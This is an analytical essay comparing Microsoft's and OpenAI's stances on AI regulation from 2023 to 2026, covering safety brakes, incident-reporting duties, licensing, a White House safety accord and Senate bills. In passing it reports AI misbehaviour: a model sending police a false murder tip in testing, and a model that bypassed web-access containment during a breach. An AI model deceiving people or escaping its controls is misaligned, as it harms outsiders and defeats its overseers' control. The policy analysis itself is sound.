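In September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for AI development to slow down, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated support for embedded evaluators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid 'Slowdown' Debate* (2026). As the name suggests, these evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could watch a model develop instead of testing only the finished product. Amodei and Altman had both raised the same idea. In October, Nadella called for an emergency brake that would always let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026).

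Smith made his fullest statement of the year in a BBC interview released on 11 October. Constantin (2026) sets out three measures in *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft's Brad Smith tells the BBC*.

The first is the safety brake, for any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Smith wanted it both at the companies running the models and in the cloud infrastructure the models run on. The 2023 proposal had the same two layers but did not include autonomous devices.

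The second is a legal duty to report incidents. If an AI agent escapes control and gains access to someone's systems, the victim should be told, as already happens after a data breach. The proposal responded to recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had misbehaved, including a case in which an Anthropic model, during testing, sent the police a false tip about a murder.

Smith called the third measure, which is the closest to a licence, the biggest and most important. The summary at the top of Constantin's article says he wants "government sign-off before release", but the body describes the measure as "whether" government evaluators should sign off frontier models. Smith's quoted words are also cautious: he said that people know how to do this for other products and should "build on that knowledge and think about how to apply it to AI". The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less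 regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, which carries the Reuters report of the interview, describes independent evaluators "able to vet" new developments and does not mention sign-off.

This wording matters because a law that forbids a company to release a model until a government evaluator approves it is a licensing requirement, whatever people call it. Microsoft already has a weaker arrangement with CAISI and AISI, in which evaluators only test the model and give advice. Smith's comparison with passenger aircraft suggests mandatory approval, since an airline cannot fly an uncertified aircraft, and he had used aeroplanes to explain licensing in London in 2023. But in the quoted words, he raised government approval only as a question.

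Smith was clearer about wanting law as well as voluntary pledges. He called pledges such as the recent White House accord a good step but no longer enough. Two days after the interview came out, he told reporters in Dublin that AI needs "real and effective safety standards" and that companies and governments should write them quickly (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

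Smith wanted Britain to lead on binding rules because he thought AISI was the best in the world at testing models. He also considered it a strength that officials in Washington view London differently from Brussels. But Britain did not yet have binding rules for frontier models. AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements, and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if that system proved insufficient. The unpublished American framework may also prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

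### The proposals of 2023 and 2026 compared

The 2026 column below relies on press reports of the BBC interview, which give much less detail than the 2023 white paper. Smith may still favour something these reports leave out.

| | 2023 blueprint | October 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A new regulator for frontier models | No new agency reported; Britain and its AISI to lead |
| Model licence | Required for the most capable models | Not mentioned by name |
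| Data-centre licence | Required for facilities that run those models | None reported |
| Customer checks | KYC rules for sensitive uses | None reported |
| Brakes | Required for AI that controls critical infrastructure | The same, plus autonomous devices |
| Incident reports | Reports to the regulator, as part of the licensing scheme | A separate legal duty, with notice to victims |
| Pre-release evaluation | Internal and external testing, with results to the regulator | Government evaluators might sign off models |

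Microsoft has kept more of its proposal for safety brakes than of its other proposals. The proposed duty to report incidents is now broader. It would no longer depend on holding a licence, and it would also protect outsiders whose systems an agent has damaged.

Model evaluation has also moved towards government. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI, that had reviewed GPT-4 and other frontier models before release. The blueprint would have added outside testers and a regulator. In 2026 Smith was talking about government testers.

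Microsoft's dropping of data-centre licences and customer checks is harder to interpret. Both would have placed duties on its cloud business, which gives it a reason to drop them. But critics had argued that the licences would protect Microsoft from competitors and send customers to its data centres. If they were right, Microsoft has stopped asking for the parts of the scheme that would have helped it most. That counts somewhat against the theory that it supported licensing to keep rivals out, unless it concluded that no such law was coming.

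### Steady support or fair-weather support?

On one reading of the record, Microsoft's view has hardly changed, and Smith presents whichever part of it his audience might accept. He asked for brakes in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In 2023 and again in July 2026, he wanted frontier models assessed before release. In between, he faced a Senate committee whose chairman objected even to standards, and asking that committee for a licensing agency would have achieved nothing. On this view, his praise for Britain in 2026 was a way of proposing regulation that Washington would not dismiss as European.

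The less flattering reading is that Microsoft supports regulation in general but loses interest when a particular bill might pass. Smith endorsed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in 2023, when it was still an outline. The California legislature passed SB 1047 with two of Microsoft's own ideas in it, and Microsoft said nothing in public. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would let developers deploy advanced models only if they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and gave it the information it needed. Microsoft does not appear to have endorsed that bill either.

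The moratorium is the best evidence for the second reading. A company that wants uniform national rules can oppose differing state laws without contradicting itself, but it would ask Congress to pass the national rules first, or at least at the same time. If the Financial Times was right, Microsoft instead supported removing the state rules with nothing to replace them. The lobbying was private, so outsiders cannot tell how hard Microsoft pushed or whether it asked for federal safety rules in the same meetings. Humphries's defence suggests it wanted a federal approach of some kind.

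Smith's opinion about what the law should eventually require seems fairly steady, but Microsoft's willingness to spend political effort on a particular law does not. That willingness matters more to a lawmaker who needs support for a bill. Smith's statements from October 2026 cannot settle the question, because by then the government was already restricting models and clear rules had become useful to Microsoft's business. A better test would be whether Microsoft supported a bill that let government evaluators block a release, including one of its own.

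## How does Microsoft's stance compare with OpenAI's?

In May 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted a government agency to license frontier models. Microsoft later kept mostly quiet about individual bills, while OpenAI publicly opposed some of them and then, in 2026, asked Congress for a specific list of mandatory rules.

### A looser partnership

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. OpenAI trained its models on Azure, and Microsoft sold them to cloud customers and built them into its own products.

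The companies also shared a safety process. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that they had set up the procedures of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff from both companies prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product that used the model, since it could add safeguards such as content filters at that stage.

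The board depended on both companies respecting it. In 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms as OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. The new terms also lifted the earlier contract's restrictions on Microsoft independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

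Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the terms of their partnership again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, though its products normally reach Azure first. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

Microsoft is now OpenAI's shareholder, supplier, reseller and competitor. It released MAI-Thinking-1 two months after the April deal. The companies' announcements of the new terms do not mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it is unclear whether the board still reviews models. If it doesn't, Microsoft has lost its formal say in whether an OpenAI model is safe to release, because Microsoft's own safety framework mostly does not cover other companies' models.

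### OpenAI's changing requests

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. A week later, Altman and two of his co-founders published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, to inspect the most advanced projects. It opposed applying "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" to less capable models.

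That exemption is relevant to TIME's June 2023 report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that carries heavy duties under the Act. TIME noted that Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. Critics called this hypocrisy, but someone can consistently want strict rules for future models and light ones for GPT-3. That position is harder to reconcile with Altman's remark in May 2023, which he soon took back, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act.

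OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one.

By March 2025, less than two years after asking for a licence that the government could revoke, OpenAI was no longer asking for a strict federal law either. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, in which participating companies would get relief from state AI laws through federal preemption.

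It changed direction again in 2026. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Lehane asked for:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents;
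- monitoring for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend;
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- alignment evaluations that a model must go through before deployment.

OpenAI also backed four California bills on subjects such as independent evaluation and standards for auditors. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states set a standard that Congress can later make national. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI had pushed to toughen a California law it first opposed, and that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

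Six days later, Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers' models. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Recent incidents may have influenced OpenAI. In August, it disclosed that the model behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The notice rule Lehane proposed would cover a case like that.

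Altman also supported slowing down, at least at his own company. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," he told CNBC on 29 September, a day after OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In that remark he described OpenAI's own choices and did not call for a law that would slow everyone.

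### The White House accord

On the day of that interview, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed on its behalf.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems.

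The accord is voluntary for now and has no penalties, but the signatories wrote that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

In December the White House published dates for the six companies. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are due to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

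Microsoft did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it and circulated it beforehand, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

Microsoft does not appear to have explained why it did not sign, or to have signed since. The December dates cover only the original six signatories. The closest thing to an explanation is Brad Smith's remark in October that such pledges were a good step but no longer enough. This is a poor explanation, because a company can sign a weak pledge and still ask for a law, as OpenAI did.

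There are two possible explanations, both of them guesses. Microsoft may not have seen itself as a frontier developer, since it mostly sells other companies' models and its own may fall below the usual legal thresholds. But Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, signed. Microsoft might also have objected to the external auditor. Under its own framework, its experts decide case by case whether to bring in outside evaluators, whereas the accord expects outside checks to be routine.

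### Two Senate bills

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have taken a public position on it.

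Cruz was negotiating a different bill with the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so these terms come from Reuters' sources, as reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

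*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks in mid-September. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the negotiations could let the industry police itself. A power to block releases would be the opposite of self-policing, but much would depend on who ran the tests, which the negotiators were still arguing about. OpenAI's support for the talks is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a government veto. Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on this draft either.

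### Five points of comparison

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or sign-off | Asked for licences in 2023; raised government sign-off as a question in 2026 | Asked for licences in 2023; asked for mandatory evaluations before deployment in 2026 |
| Data centres | Asked for licences in 2023; no recent request | Suggested tracking computing power in 2023; no licence request |
| State laws | Silent on the main bills; reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium | Opposed SB 1047 and sought preemption in 2025; backed four California bills in 2026 |
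| Voluntary pledges | Joined most of the main ones, but not the White House accord | Joined the same ones and the accord |
| Political spending | About $10 million on federal lobbying in 2024 | About $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024; its president funds a super PAC |

Microsoft sells cloud services and many companies' models, while OpenAI depends on releasing its own. This may explain some of the differences between their positions, but that is an inference, and it fits some rows better than others.

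Self-interest doesn't explain the companies' positions on pre-release evaluation well. If a regulator blocked an OpenAI model, Microsoft could still sell its customers one from Anthropic or one of its own, while OpenAI would lose its main product. That should make Microsoft more supportive of mandatory evaluation, yet OpenAI's 2026 request is more specific. OpenAI may have had more reason to want settled rules, since officials had already pressed it to delay GPT-5.6 without publishing their criteria. Lehane asked for evaluation gates, but a gate that the developer or its chosen auditor controls is much weaker than a licence from a government agency. Neither company has clearly asked in 2026 for a requirement that government approve models.

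The companies' business positions explain their 2023 difference on data centres fairly well. The licence might have brought Microsoft customers, while OpenAI rented its computing and had little reason to propose rules for its supplier. But Microsoft would also have had to step in when a customer's safety brake failed, which is a serious burden for a company to request.

State laws on frontier models apply directly to OpenAI, so it has a strong reason to negotiate over their details. Microsoft's own models may still be too small for California's law to cover, which could explain why it kept quiet. That would not explain the reported lobbying for the moratorium, but the moratorium would also have blocked many other state AI laws that affect Microsoft's products. OpenAI's record is about as inconsistent. It opposed SB 1047 but supported the 2026 bills, and this shift is easier to explain by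 a change in politics than by its business, which depended on releasing models in both years.

Microsoft and Amazon may have had the same reason for not signing the accord, since both run large clouds that host other companies' models, but Google also runs a large cloud and did sign. Microsoft does not object to voluntary pledges in general, as it had joined OpenAI in earlier ones, including the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

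Microsoft's political spending partly reflects its size. It lobbies on taxes, defence contracts, immigration and much else, so its $10 million total is a poor measure of how hard it works on AI. OpenAI's lobbying budget is smaller but grew almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife are also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The donations are personal, and OpenAI is not responsible for them in the way it is for its own lobbying. Still, legislators would reasonably take them into account when judging OpenAI's support for state safety laws.
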